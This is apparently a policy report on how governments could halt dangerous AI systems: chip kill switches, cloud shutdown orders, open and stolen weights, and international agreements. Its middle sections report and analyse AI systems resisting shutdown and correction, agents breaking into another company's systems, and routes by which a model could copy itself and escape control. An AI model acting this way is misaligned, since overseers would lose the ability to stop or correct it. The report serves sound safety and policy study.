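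Ansari rates hardware off-switches as "requires R&D", the third of his four levels of readiness. He doubts that 40,000 transistors per block would be enough once designers add protection against attackers who measure a chip's power use or disrupt its voltage. He also argues that the switches need not be unbreakable. For companies and criminal groups, it is enough that unlocking a chip costs more than obeying the rules. A government with a specialised laboratory could probably unlock individual chips, but unlocking thousands would be impractical and would leave traces for inspectors.

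Time is a bigger obstacle. Ansari cites an estimate that licensed chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become common enough. If the work began in January 2027, they would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Until then, a government has to rely on people at the data centre.

### What chipmakers object to, and what exists today

Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, argues that a built-in kill switch would be a security hole. In August 2025 it said, "There is no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor" (quoted in Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips*, 2025). It also denied that its products had any backdoor allowing remote access or control (Taipei Times, 2025).

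Petrie's off-switch would not be secret, and his blocks store no secret key that a thief could extract. But the objection still applies to the authority that holds the signing keys. A thief could use those keys to license any chip, and destroying every copy would permanently disable all the chips that depended on them. Petrie proposes keeping backups in several places and requiring several independent parties to approve each use.

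Buyers abroad also object on political grounds, because an off-switch would give power over everyone else's computers to the few countries that control chip production. Ansari expects many governments to find that unacceptable. One proposed remedy is to require a majority of a group of governments to agree before a chip loses its licence, but nobody has worked out the details.

Chipmakers have also questioned whether much milder measures are practical. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require them to track advanced chips and tell the government if they suspect diversion to banned users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's requirements untested and potentially unworkable. Yet Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's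 sponsors, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that of course they could track the chips, but never put this in writing. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

The evidence supports Foster's claim about location. A server at a known place sends a chip a message, and the chip replies with proof of its identity. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Engineers have demonstrated this on H100s, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. Reuters reported in 2025 that Google already tracked the AI chips in its own data centres.

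Nvidia has since made some concessions to its critics. It now requires some foreign cloud companies to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that verifies which chips they have and where. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. In early December congressional leaders agreed to put the Chip Security Act into the annual defence bill, which Congress has yet to pass (Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*).

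Location tracking would help officials send an order to the right building, but it can't turn a chip off. Foster plans a bill next year that would require advanced chips to verify an operating licence before connecting. Some of the parts already exist in Nvidia's H100, which has identity keys fused into it at the factory, accepts only signed firmware and counts the operations it performs. But Nvidia built these features to protect cloud customers from one another, and they do not stop an owner with physical access from tampering with the chip.

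### An order that covers two clouds out of three

Suppose a developer runs a model on three clouds. Cloud A handles 50% of requests, Cloud B 30% and Cloud C 20%. Officials discover that an agent built on the model is stealing money, and they order A and B to stop running the model immediately. They leave out C, either because they don't know about it or because its servers are abroad.

A and B comply within an hour. The developer's software detects the failures and redirects requests to C, which has spare capacity for another 10% of the original traffic. The service now runs at 30% of its former level. Most users see error messages, so the shutdown appears to be working.

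The agent needs only one working connection. Even if its program did not follow the redirection and picked a cloud at random each time, each attempt would have a 20% chance of reaching C, and the chance of ten failures in a row would be 0.8^10, or about 11%. The agent would probably be stealing again within seconds, while thousands of harmless users had lost their service.

Checking compliance could make the mistake worse, because A and B can truthfully certify that they have stopped the model, and their power and usage records will match. Officials would discover that the model was still running elsewhere only by sending test requests from outside or by asking the developer for a list of every host.

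Officials should have also sent the order to the developer, which can normally withdraw the model from all three clouds. The US government did this in June and needed to instruct only Anthropic. If the developer refused, officials could ask banks to freeze the accounts the agent was using. That would block thefts through those accounts wherever the model was running, and affect far fewer people than shutting down two clouds.

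### Perez's duties at several sites

Perez proposes a law that would prevent gaps like this one. Every company able to halt an agent would have to maintain the means to do so and use them when ordered. Before a system went into service, those companies, including C in the example, would also have to agree on a shutdown plan that bound them all.

He would also give the agency overseeing the system emergency powers over infrastructure, including computing providers, companies that host models and the gateways that carry an agent's requests to its tools. An order would have to name the activity to stop, give reasons and limit the disruption to other users. The order would expire after a short period unless the agency showed again that it was necessary.

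Voluntary cooperation can achieve some of this. After the Conficker worm began spreading in November 2008, antivirus companies, domain registries and service providers worked together to contain it. But a participant later recalled that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". A cloud company that earns money from the model being shut down has more reason to withhold cooperation than an antivirus company fighting a worm.

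When more companies can stop a system, there are more ways to fake a stop order. In one case Perez describes, a stranger changed his display name to match an agent's owner's. The agent then followed his instructions to shut itself down, delete its files and hand over its administrative privileges. Perez therefore wants companies to use systems the agent cannot control to verify who sent a stop command and whether that person has the authority to give it.

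His proposal leaves open who would coordinate the companies during an emergency. A single agency would need a working contact at every site and staff who could put the steps in the right order, while several agencies might give conflicting instructions. Small hosting companies would struggle to keep trained staff on call. A law could limit the strictest duties to companies that run frontier models or agents with access to money and critical systems. It could also require the developer to keep an up-to-date list of everyone who must receive an order.

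## Copies that cannot be recalled and systems that resist

A shutdown order works by compelling people to act. A court can fine a developer, jail its executives or seize its servers, but once strangers have copies of the model's weights, the people named in the order may no longer be able to stop the model. An order can also fail while the developer holds the only copy, if the system itself resists shutdown.

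### What it takes to run a published model

Memory is the main hardware limit on running a model, because the chips have to hold its weights. Qwen 3.8 27B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 27 billion weights, which take up 54 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Users often round the weights to 4 bits. This lowers quality somewhat but shrinks the file to 13.5 gigabytes, small enough to fit on a gaming graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory.

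The strongest open-weight models are much larger. One with a trillion weights takes up about 500 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight. A single server with eight H100 chips could run it, since the chips have 640 gigabytes of memory in total. They would draw up to 5.6 kilowatts, about as much as two electric kettles. An electricity supplier would not notice that much demand, though it would notice a 70-megawatt training site.

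In late 2026 the best open-weight models trail the most capable closed ones by some months. A government that stops a dangerous closed model therefore gains time, but perhaps not much, and on narrow tasks it may gain none. In Anthropic's tests, the open-weight Kimi K2.7 found the same software flaws that had led to the shutdown of Fable 5.

Anyone who has the weights can also train them further, which can remove a model's refusals or add abilities. The original developer has never seen or tested the resulting model. Researchers are trying to build models that resist such changes, but *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* puts these methods in its lowest category of readiness, for technology that has no working prototype.

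### What a government can still restrict

After an open-weight model is released, officials can still act against the companies that make it easy to use. Few people own a server with eight H100s, so most users of a large model rent a server or use somebody else's service. An order to cloud companies would cut those users off. An order to download sites would stop most newcomers, although people who already have the file could keep sharing it privately.

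Limits on large-scale computing also remain partly effective. A single server can run a model for a small group, but running a huge number of agents at once or retraining the model heavily takes many more chips. These measures reduce how many people use a model and how intensively, but they do little to stop a capable criminal with one server.

Websites and banks can refuse to deal with an AI agent wherever its model runs, but in the United States their legal right to do so is unsettled. Perez expects disputes over blocking agents to start from older cases about automated data collection. In one, LinkedIn blocked a company called hiQ from copying its users' profiles. The courts first ordered LinkedIn to restore hiQ's access, and more than five years passed before LinkedIn prevailed through its contract terms and a settlement.

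Going further would mean monitoring personal computers, which *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* aims to exempt from any international halt unless sufficiently advanced models have already spread. According to the paper, regulating dangerous AI after deployment would require much more invasive measures and might be impossible.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, a government can no longer fully control the model. Requiring approval before release therefore matters more for open weights than for a hosted service, which officials can stop later. Such a rule would burden researchers and small companies that rely on open models, and it would bind only developers within the government's reach.

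### Stolen weights and deletion orders

A thief who copies a closed model's weights gets the frontier model without the months of delay. The original stays in place, so the developer may not notice. At 10 gigabits per second, a 500-gigabyte file takes less than seven minutes to copy. A thief who slowed the transfer to 100 megabits per second to avoid attention would need about 11 hours. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) advise governments to strengthen security around model weights, which is much easier than finding stolen copies.

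The same speed makes it hard to verify compliance with a deletion order, such as the Federal Trade Commission's order to the photo company Everalbum. An inspector can confirm that a particular server no longer holds the file, but ruling out other copies would mean searching every drive that the company's staff, contractors and cloud suppliers have used.

Software can help find exact copies of a model by computing a short code, or fingerprint, from the whole file, but changing even one weight changes the fingerprint. Perez adds that further training can make a modified model hard to recognise at all. Inspectors could compare its answers with the original's, but similar answers are only a clue that it was copied, since different developers often train on similar data.

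Perez thinks an agency that supervises a company continuously could learn to check whether it has deleted the weights, while a court that issues a single order usually lacks the access and expertise. The most useful evidence is a record the company made before any dispute of where it kept the weights and who opened or copied them. Such a record would still miss a copy made by someone who bypassed the record-keeping.

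Deletion may also be the wrong remedy for a frontier model. Investigators need the weights to find out what went wrong, and the AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to preserve them. Keeping one sealed copy outside the control of the developer's product team would preserve the evidence and make it harder to put the model back into use.

### Why a system might avoid being switched off

An AI system can resist shutdown without having an instinct for survival. If it pursues a goal and can foresee that shutdown would stop it from reaching that goal, then avoiding shutdown is a useful step. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot that is sent for coffee and can't fetch it if it is "dead". To say that such a system "prefers" to keep running means only that it acts in ways that keep it running.

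Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked in *The Off-Switch Game* when a system would have a reason not to disable its off switch. In their game, a robot tries to do what is best for a human but isn't sure what she wants. When considering an action, it can bypass the switch and act, turn itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

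Suppose the robot believes that the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4:

- If it acts at once, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2.
- If it turns itself off, the value is 0.
- If it waits for a human who knows the true value, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = +6.

The robot does best by waiting for the human's decision, because the human allows the good action and blocks the bad one. The robot has a reason to keep its switch working, since it learns from that decision.

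The robot loses that reason to wait if it is certain of the action's value. If it is sure that the action is worth +10, acting and waiting both give +10, and any chance that the human will wrongly stop it makes waiting worse. A robot that is sure of +10 when the true value is −20 will also see no benefit in waiting, even though people built the switch for exactly this case.

The robot's reason to wait for the human also weakens if she makes mistakes. Suppose she chooses wrongly with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth 6 × (1 − e) − 8 × e, or 6 − 14e, which reaches zero when e is about 43%. Above that, this robot does better to turn itself off, which is safe but means it does nothing useful.

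A robot that is more confident in its action is more dangerous, because its alternative to waiting is to act. The payoffs below are still +10 and −20:

| Robot's belief that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a faultless human | Human error rate at which waiting stops being best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | +6 | 43% |
| 90% | +7 | +9 | 18% |
| 99% | +9.7 | +9.9 | 2% |
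| 100% | +10 | +10 | Any error at all |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car that should not offer an off switch to the unaccompanied toddler it is taking to preschool. If an official often stopped harmless systems, a confident machine would have a similar reason to discount the official's judgement.

Their calculations assume that people make serious mistakes less often than trivial ones. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) removes this assumption and solves the game for any belief the robot might hold and any pattern of human error. The robot's choice still depends on only five statistics.

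Designers can't fix the problem by making a system as unsure as possible, because it would then be poor at choosing what to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss grows when the system has more actions to choose from. The game also assumes that the robot can learn about the action's value only from the human. If it could find out another way, it might disable the switch, investigate, and decide for itself.

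### The price of indifference to shutdown

Another approach is to make a system indifferent to shutdown by compensating it. If it expects to earn 6 points by continuing, its designers give it 6 points for shutting down, so it gains nothing by avoiding the shutdown button. However, *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) points out that the system might find another use for the button's parts. Even a gain of 0.1 points would then be enough to make it avoid the button. The compensation also gives the system no reason to build the same button into other systems it creates.

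Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, shows that the difficulty is more general. He wants an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves three theorems about agents that satisfy some ordinary-looking conditions on their preferences:

1. An agent that prefers the button unpressed will try to prevent the pressing, and one that prefers it pressed will try to cause it.
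2. An agent that discriminates between outcomes finely enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences.
3. An agent patient enough to be useful will accept costs now to influence the button later, and the more patient it is, the more it will pay.

The more patient a system is, the more it will give up to avoid being shut down. Suppose a system earns one unit of value a day and can give up value today to prevent a shutdown tonight. If it values each day half as much as the day before, its whole future is worth one unit, so it will give up at most that. If it values each day at 90% of the day before, it will give up to 9 units, and at 99%, up to 99. Long projects need patient systems, which have the most to lose from a shutdown.

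Thornley leaves open the possibility that the problem can be solved. An agent that leaves the shutdown button alone must break at least one of his conditions, so researchers can check each one to see whether a useful agent could break it. On a first look, he found none that clearly worked.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) disputes how much these results show about catastrophe. He observes that nobody in Thornley's basic model asks the agent to stop. A request is evidence that something may be wrong, so an agent that cares at all about what people want could change its mind on hearing it. Thorstad gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when he tells it to.

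He makes a related objection to a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, which assumes that training places no limits on behaviour in unfamiliar situations. He argues that a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one.

Thorstad is right that the theorems do not establish how likely a disastrous refusal is. They show what follows if a system has certain preferences, and whether real systems have them is an empirical question. But his reply relies on the system caring about human wishes and understanding the request correctly. A government may need to stop a system because its developer failed to ensure one of those conditions.

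He also argues that some proposed remedies reduce an agent's performance too much. Building on Thornley's ideas, Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents in simple grid games to be neutral about how long they run. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short game or 100 in a longer one. An ordinary agent extends the game and collects 100, while a neutral agent picks each length half the time and averages 50.5. The loss grows without limit as the coins in the longer game increase. A regulator might accept this loss for an agent with access to a power grid, but few companies would accept it for an ordinary office assistant.

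Perez describes two other proposals. Alessio Benavoli and colleagues prove that no finite penalty for ignoring a shutdown command is always enough, since a large enough reward could outweigh it, so designers would have to rank the command above every other goal. Vincent Conitzer suggests building a system whose main goal is to be switched off. While it is too weak to do this, it does useful work. If it became strong enough to defeat its containment, it would shut itself down. The scheme protects people only if developers then stop building stronger systems.

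### How often systems resist

Current models sometimes carry on after a request to stop. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) found in *ShutdownMod* that seven models failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of responses, depending on the setting. The models generally failed more often when they could not verify the request.

Resistance is rarer in the public record. Perez found it in two of 1,213 incidents. In 2022 a Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it. In 2025 the chatbot Grok kept inserting a political theme into unrelated answers, despite its operators' first attempts to correct it. Neither incident clearly shows a system planning to prevent its own shutdown. But Perez's data end in May 2026, before the Hugging Face break-in, and they would not include a system that avoided being stopped without anyone noticing.

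Even low rates of non-compliance can matter when many agents are running. If an operator asked 10,000 agents to stop, between 80 and 360 would carry on at the rates Biyani and colleagues found. Perez therefore argues that stopping an agent must depend on external controls that the agent cannot alter.

### Whether a model can keep copies of itself running

Outside controls would fail if a model could escape from its owner's machines. To do this unaided, it would have to copy out its own weights, pay for or break into suitable computers, and keep the copy running without anyone noticing.

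Britain's AI Security Institute tested the steps of self-replication separately in 2025. The models could rent cloud servers and get past simple security to copy weights, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that lasted. The institute concluded that they posed no credible threat of self-replication at the time. Those models were much weaker than today's, so the result is poor evidence of the limits of current models.

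The agents in the Hugging Face break-in showed several of the skills required, though breaking into another company's systems is different from moving the model itself. OpenAI could halt the agents by ending its own tests, but that would not have stopped an independent copy on someone else's server.

A large model would also be hard to hide, because it needs hundreds of gigabytes of fast memory, which somebody owns and pays to run. A small one could spread across ordinary computers but would probably be less able to keep itself running. For now, trouble seems more likely to come from a person who deliberately sets up an open-weight model as an agent and gives it money, and police can look for that person.

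The nearest existing practice is the botnet takedown, in which authorities or companies disrupt a network of infected computers. American courts issued emergency orders against the Waledac and Coreflood botnets in 2010 and 2011. Perez notes that such operations work only after investigators have identified the machines through which they can disrupt the network. Attribution was also a key need in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, an exercise in which participants played senior American officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Without attribution, they could not easily decide how to respond internationally.

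### Last-resort options

If a dangerous system had spread around the world, ordinary shutdown orders would reach only some of its copies. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) assumes an imminent and catastrophic threat from such a system and examines three extreme responses that the United States might be able to carry out alone and at short notice.

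| Option | How it would work | Why it might fail | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic pulse | Nuclear warheads explode in space and damage electronics below | Buildings shield equipment, and each blast covers a limited area | Wrecked power grids and a risk of nuclear war |
| Internet shutdown | Operators disrupt the systems that direct traffic, or physically disconnect key equipment | The internet has many alternative routes and owners | Severe disruption of essential services |
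| Hunter AI | Specialised AI tools find and attack the rogue system | The tools are speculative and might lose to a sophisticated opponent | The tools could themselves escape control |

The pulse is the only one of the three that might quickly destroy hardware worldwide, but its effect on real equipment is very uncertain. At its peak, it could produce 500 volts in a wire one centimetre long, enough to ruin small components. A windowless building with metal siding would weaken the field tenfold, and data centres may offer better protection than ordinary homes. The pulse could therefore destroy much of the equipment that people depend on while leaving the intended targets working.

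The number of warheads is another obstacle. Vermeer estimates that one explosion would produce a strong field over roughly 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the mainland United States would take about 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. The explosions would have to be staggered because the atmosphere needs time to recover after each one. Other nuclear powers could easily mistake the operation for a first strike and retaliate.

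Even if the pulse worked, it would have to harm the AI more than it harmed people's ability to fight back. A system with backups or shielded machines might recover while hospitals, telephone networks and the electricity supply were still down.

An internet shutdown could slow the copies' spread and make it harder for them to work together, but a copy on a disconnected server could keep running. The people trying to find that server would lose much of their communications. Using hunter AI against the copies would do less damage to bystanders if it worked, but a government would be releasing a second autonomous system to deal with the first.

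Vermeer concludes that none of these tools is likely to be reliable, and that governments need to plan together before a crisis. He leaves out local measures, such as isolating networks and cutting power to data centres, because they would be hard to apply worldwide. A government would want to try those first, while it could still find where the system was running.

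## Shutdowns across borders

A government may be unable to stop an AI system because it runs in another country. It may also lose a system that its own companies and ministries use if another government shuts it down. Solving the first problem worsens the second, because any power that lets one state shut down AI abroad makes the supply less secure for everyone else.

### Pressure on a foreign provider

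A government has the most power over a foreign company that has staff or property within its borders. Its courts can seize the company's bank accounts and punish local managers for contempt. If the company has neither staff nor property there, it may ignore a fine, because courts rarely enforce another country's regulatory penalties.

A government can also threaten to shut the company out of its market. The European Commission, for example, can require a developer to withdraw a general-purpose model from the EU. The threat is stronger when the market is larger. Suppose a developer keeps a quarter of its revenue as profit in every country. In a country that supplies 4% of its revenue, its annual profit equals 1% of worldwide revenue. A fine of 3% of worldwide revenue would take three years of that profit, so the developer might well leave. If the country supplied 25% of revenue, the annual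 profit there would be 6.25% of worldwide revenue, which is a good reason to stay and comply.

If the government only wants to keep its residents from using the system, the developer's leaving the country works as well as complying. But leaving doesn't stop a system from doing harm from abroad. Even if Australia had banned ChatGPT last spring, OpenAI's agent would still have broken into the Medicare portal in June, because the agent was working for OpenAI, not for an Australian customer.

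A government can also block a service without the provider's help. It can tell internet companies to stop connecting users to the service's address, app stores to remove the app, and banks to refuse payments. Users can get around the connection block with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes their traffic appear to come from another country. A block may also miss products that use the same model through a server abroad.

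Several countries have blocked or restricted foreign AI services:

| Country and service | What the government did | What happened to use |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, ChatGPT, 2023 | Ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data | OpenAI blocked Italian users for about four weeks, and many turned to tools for evading the block |
| Italy, DeepSeek, 2025 | Ordered the Chinese developer to stop processing Italians' data | The app disappeared from Italian app stores |
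| South Korea, DeepSeek, 2025 | Had new downloads suspended for about ten weeks | People who already had the app could keep using it, and the website still worked |
| Indonesia and Malaysia, Grok, 2026 | Blocked the chatbot over sexualised images of real people | Both restored access within about a month, after its owner promised better safeguards |

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) measured the effect of Italy's ChatGPT ban by comparing the hourly output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. Italian programmers produced about half as much as expected for two working days and then recovered, while use of tools for evading blocks rose. Programmers are better than most people at evading blocks, so the ban probably held back ordinary users for longer.

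DeepSeek's companies told the Italian authority that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The authority still had some power over the app because Apple and Google, which distribute it, do business in Italy. Blocking an app this way can reduce casual use and get a company to negotiate, but it does little to stop a determined user.

### Court orders with worldwide effect

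Courts have already faced the question of whether one country can order a company to act everywhere, in two cases about Google's search results.

The Canadian company Equustek sued a firm called Datalink for selling its intellectual property. Datalink ignored several court orders, left British Columbia and kept selling online from unknown locations abroad. Equustek therefore asked the courts to make Google remove Datalink's websites from its search results worldwide. In 2017 Canada's Supreme Court agreed by seven votes to two. According to Gowling WLG's *Supreme Court of Canada upholds global injunction*, the majority held that a court can restrain conduct anywhere in the world when an order would not work otherwise.

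The two dissenting judges doubted that it would work even then. According to the Supreme Court of Canada's summary of their view, Datalink kept launching new sites to replace the removed ones, and customers could still find them through other search engines, links or email. The same objection would apply to an AI agent that could rent new servers.

Google then went to a court in California, which barred enforcement of the Canadian order in the United States in November 2017. The British Columbia court kept its order in force, so Google could still face consequences in Canada for ignoring it. MDWiki's *Google Inc v Equustek Solutions Inc* quotes the court's reasoning that the American ruling did not limit its power over parties within its own jurisdiction.

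Europe's top court took a narrower approach. The "right to be forgotten" lets people have some search results about themselves removed, and France's data protection authority, the CNIL, wanted Google to apply it on every version of its search engine. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-507/17* (2019) required removal only on the versions for EU member states. Google also had to discourage people in the EU from reaching the links through its other versions.

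These rulings conflict less than they seem to. The Canadian judges used a general power to stop a proven wrongdoer, while the European judges interpreted data protection law. European Law Blog's *Google v CNIL Case C-507/17* (2019) says the European decision rules out worldwide removal only "at first glance". National authorities can still order it under their own law if they weigh privacy against freedom of information.

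A court that followed *Equustek* could order a cloud company with a Canadian office to stop running a dangerous agent everywhere. But the majority relied partly on how little removing a few websites would burden Google. Stopping a popular model worldwide would hurt millions of people, so the developer could easily win under the same test. The European approach cuts off local users, which suits a chatbot that gives dangerous answers but would not stop an agent attacking from abroad.

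### When another government stops the model

The US order of June 2026 had the worldwide effect that courts hesitate to impose, and no foreign government had a say in it. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, said publicly that Britain had lost access "not by us, but by a decision taken in another country". The Spectator's *America's Anthropic blackout won't make the world safer* (2026) points out that Britain's own AI Security Institute had spent weeks helping Anthropic test the model beforehand.

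The European Union had negotiated for weeks for access to Mythos 5. Anthropic offered it in early June, and the EU lost it days later, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). On 26 June, the Commerce Department let some organisations use Mythos again, all of them American. Foreign companies that wanted to find flaws in their own software had to wait longer.

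The order probably did little immediate damage abroad, since Fable 5 had been public for only three days. It mattered more as a precedent. Elly Rostoum of CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, concluded that allied governments which build on American frontier AI depend on a supplier that Washington can cut off without warning. A writer in The Spectator, a self-described China hawk, objected that the order treated allies and adversaries alike.

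Banning all foreigners can also weaken the case for a shutdown. Chatham House notes that the restriction covered foreign safety institutes, whose tests could have helped determine whether Amazon's jailbreak was serious.

Foreign governments have three main ways to reduce this risk, and each leaves them dependent on someone.

Other countries can ask the United States for a promise of access. Leaders at the G7 summit in June discussed a "trusted partners" scheme for the most capable models. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a Stanford paper, predicts that countries will want such access for specialised work even if cheaper models meet most of their needs. But a promise helps only if the US government keeps it, and Chatham House expects countries outside the scheme to fear falling behind.

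Governments can build their own models. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, announced a $1.6 billion federal investment in the Canadian developer Cohere shortly before the November budget. "We are not waiting for the future of AI to be decided somewhere else," he had said in October, according to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*. Governments were backing national AI companies before June, so the order can explain only part of this spending.

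*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, published by the Oxford Martin School, proposes that mid-sized economies pool their computing power, and argues that together they probably have enough to build competitive frontier models. The Stanford paper raises more doubts. Each country would prefer others to bear the cost, and Washington might offer some of them separate deals to break up the group.

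Finally, they can run open-weight models on their own machines. No foreign government can recall a copy that a ministry has already downloaded. The best of these models are Chinese, so this option means accepting somewhat weaker AI and relying on Chinese developers for the next version.

### Who controls chips and clouds

A country with its own model still needs somewhere to run it. The supply of computing power gives a few countries leverage over everyone else's AI:

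| Country | What its companies control | How fast a cut-off would work |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The largest cloud platforms | Minutes to hours |
| United States | Design of the leading AI chips | Slowly, because chips already sold keep working |
| Taiwan | Manufacture of most advanced chips | Slowly, for the same reason |
| Netherlands | The machines that print the finest circuits on chips | More slowly still, because existing factories keep working |

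The United States is the only country that could both quickly shut down a foreign developer's running systems and cut off its supply of new chips. Its November 2026 rule on remote computing, aimed at China and other listed countries, shows that it is willing to restrict cloud access for this purpose. Moving a national model from an American cloud to a local data centre protects it from a sudden cut-off, but not from the slower effects of losing access to new chips.

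This leverage shrinks each time a government uses it, because customers look for other suppliers. The loss is greatest for AI models, which are the easiest part to replace. An article in The Spectator makes this point about American policy. In June the United States was blocking allies' access to models while allowing sales of powerful Nvidia chips to China. Chinese companies could not make the best chips, but a rival can copy a model or train another on its answers.

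### Why one country hesitates to stop alone

A government deciding whether to halt AI development has to consider what its rivals will do. The table below shows the outcomes for one country as invented scores, where higher is better.

| | The rival halts | The rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| **We halt** | 3 | 0 |
| **We continue** | 4 | 1 |

A country scores one point more by continuing, whatever its rival does, so both continue and get 1 each, although both would prefer to halt together and get 3 each. If a treaty imposed a 2-point penalty on a country that continued while its rival halted, that country would score only 2. Each country would then do best to halt as long as it could see that the other had halted. Halting would still be a mistake if the other continued.

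Suppose the country's own AI might cause a disaster at home, and this risk lowers the score for continuing by 2 points. Without a treaty, continuing then scores 2 or −1 and halting scores 3 or 0, so the country should halt even if its rival does not. People who disagree about whether a country should halt alone are therefore largely disagreeing about how dangerous its own systems are.

President Trump's position is consistent with the first table. In September he argued that slowing down would weaken America's lead over China. An ninh Thủ đô's *Mỹ - Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng* reports that he also rejected closer cooperation on development because the United States was so far ahead.

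Stopping one service sets a country back much less than halting development does. The controls on Fable lasted 18 days, while the best Chinese models were months behind. The race with China is therefore not a reasonable excuse for refusing to pause a single dangerous model, unless the government expects a long pause.

### What governments agreed in autumn 2026

Governments produced several statements in about two months:

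| Date | Statement | What it provides for |
|---|---|---|
| 21 September | A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, by 22 leaders | Exploring a UN-linked body to set standards and enable verification |
| 25–26 September | US and Chinese summit statements | Regular talks and a channel for reporting AI incidents |
| 9 November | Paris Call, by six countries and ten companies | Outside testing, early warnings and a means of interrupting models |
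| November | US and Chinese accounts of talks in Shenzhen | Human control of AI, with no joint text on the military promise |
| 23 November | Appeal by the UN Secretary-General | A global framework within a year |

The American and Chinese announcements in September nearly match. Both, as quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), promise a channel for incidents and another meeting in November. The main difference in wording is that the White House refers to AI as "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it. According to An ninh Thủ đô, neither government explained what counts as an incident, how the channel would work or which agency would answer it.

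Such a channel could be very useful after an event like the Hugging Face break-in. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese network, Chinese officials might mistake it for a state attack, and a quick message explaining that the agents had escaped from a test could prevent retaliation. But Washington could send that message only once it knew what had happened, and OpenAI did not trace the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents until four days after Hugging Face announced it. The agreement also gives neither country a right to ask the other for a shutdown.

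After the US and Chinese leaders met again in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an agreement that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such commitment in the written statements. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump also mentioned "joint guardrails" without giving details.

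Developers that signed the Paris Call promised to set up ways to interrupt their models, and governments promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm across borders (ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026)). Signatories also agreed to strengthen early warnings about serious incidents and study a special mechanism for international cooperation.

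Anthropic and OpenAI signed the international declaration on AI safety and security, but it gives no government authority to make them switch off their hosted models, which both could already do. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French announcement included no timetable or penalties. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway as the signatory countries. Bessent took part in the meeting, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta.

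The September call by 22 leaders went further in one respect by proposing that governments meet when AI systems cross capability thresholds. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the call did not define those thresholds and that the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* adds that the leaders did not ask for a slowdown.

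UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed that call. On 23 November he asked countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). He can convene governments but cannot bind them. Chatham House considers global measures such as model kill switches and emergency backchannels a "non-starter" without the United States and its AI companies.

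### A treaty to halt AI together

In July more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies called for an international capacity to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Perez records that the signatories included Amodei and senior scientists at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They were asking governments to prepare a way to slow down together, which would require some kind of agreement between states.

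*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* compares several plans for shutting down dangerous AI across borders. One of them, *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2024), proposes a treaty to prevent superintelligent AI for two decades. Member countries would license AI development above set amounts of computing power, prohibit AI that improves itself, and require developers to show that their systems are safe.

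Another plan, called Last-minute Wake-up, assumes that leaders act only after AI has caused serious harm. They would deal with the emergency first and then monitor computing power worldwide. Under a plan like this, inspectors could check compliance in four steps:

1. Members declare their AI chips, and inspectors compare the declarations with chipmakers' sales records.
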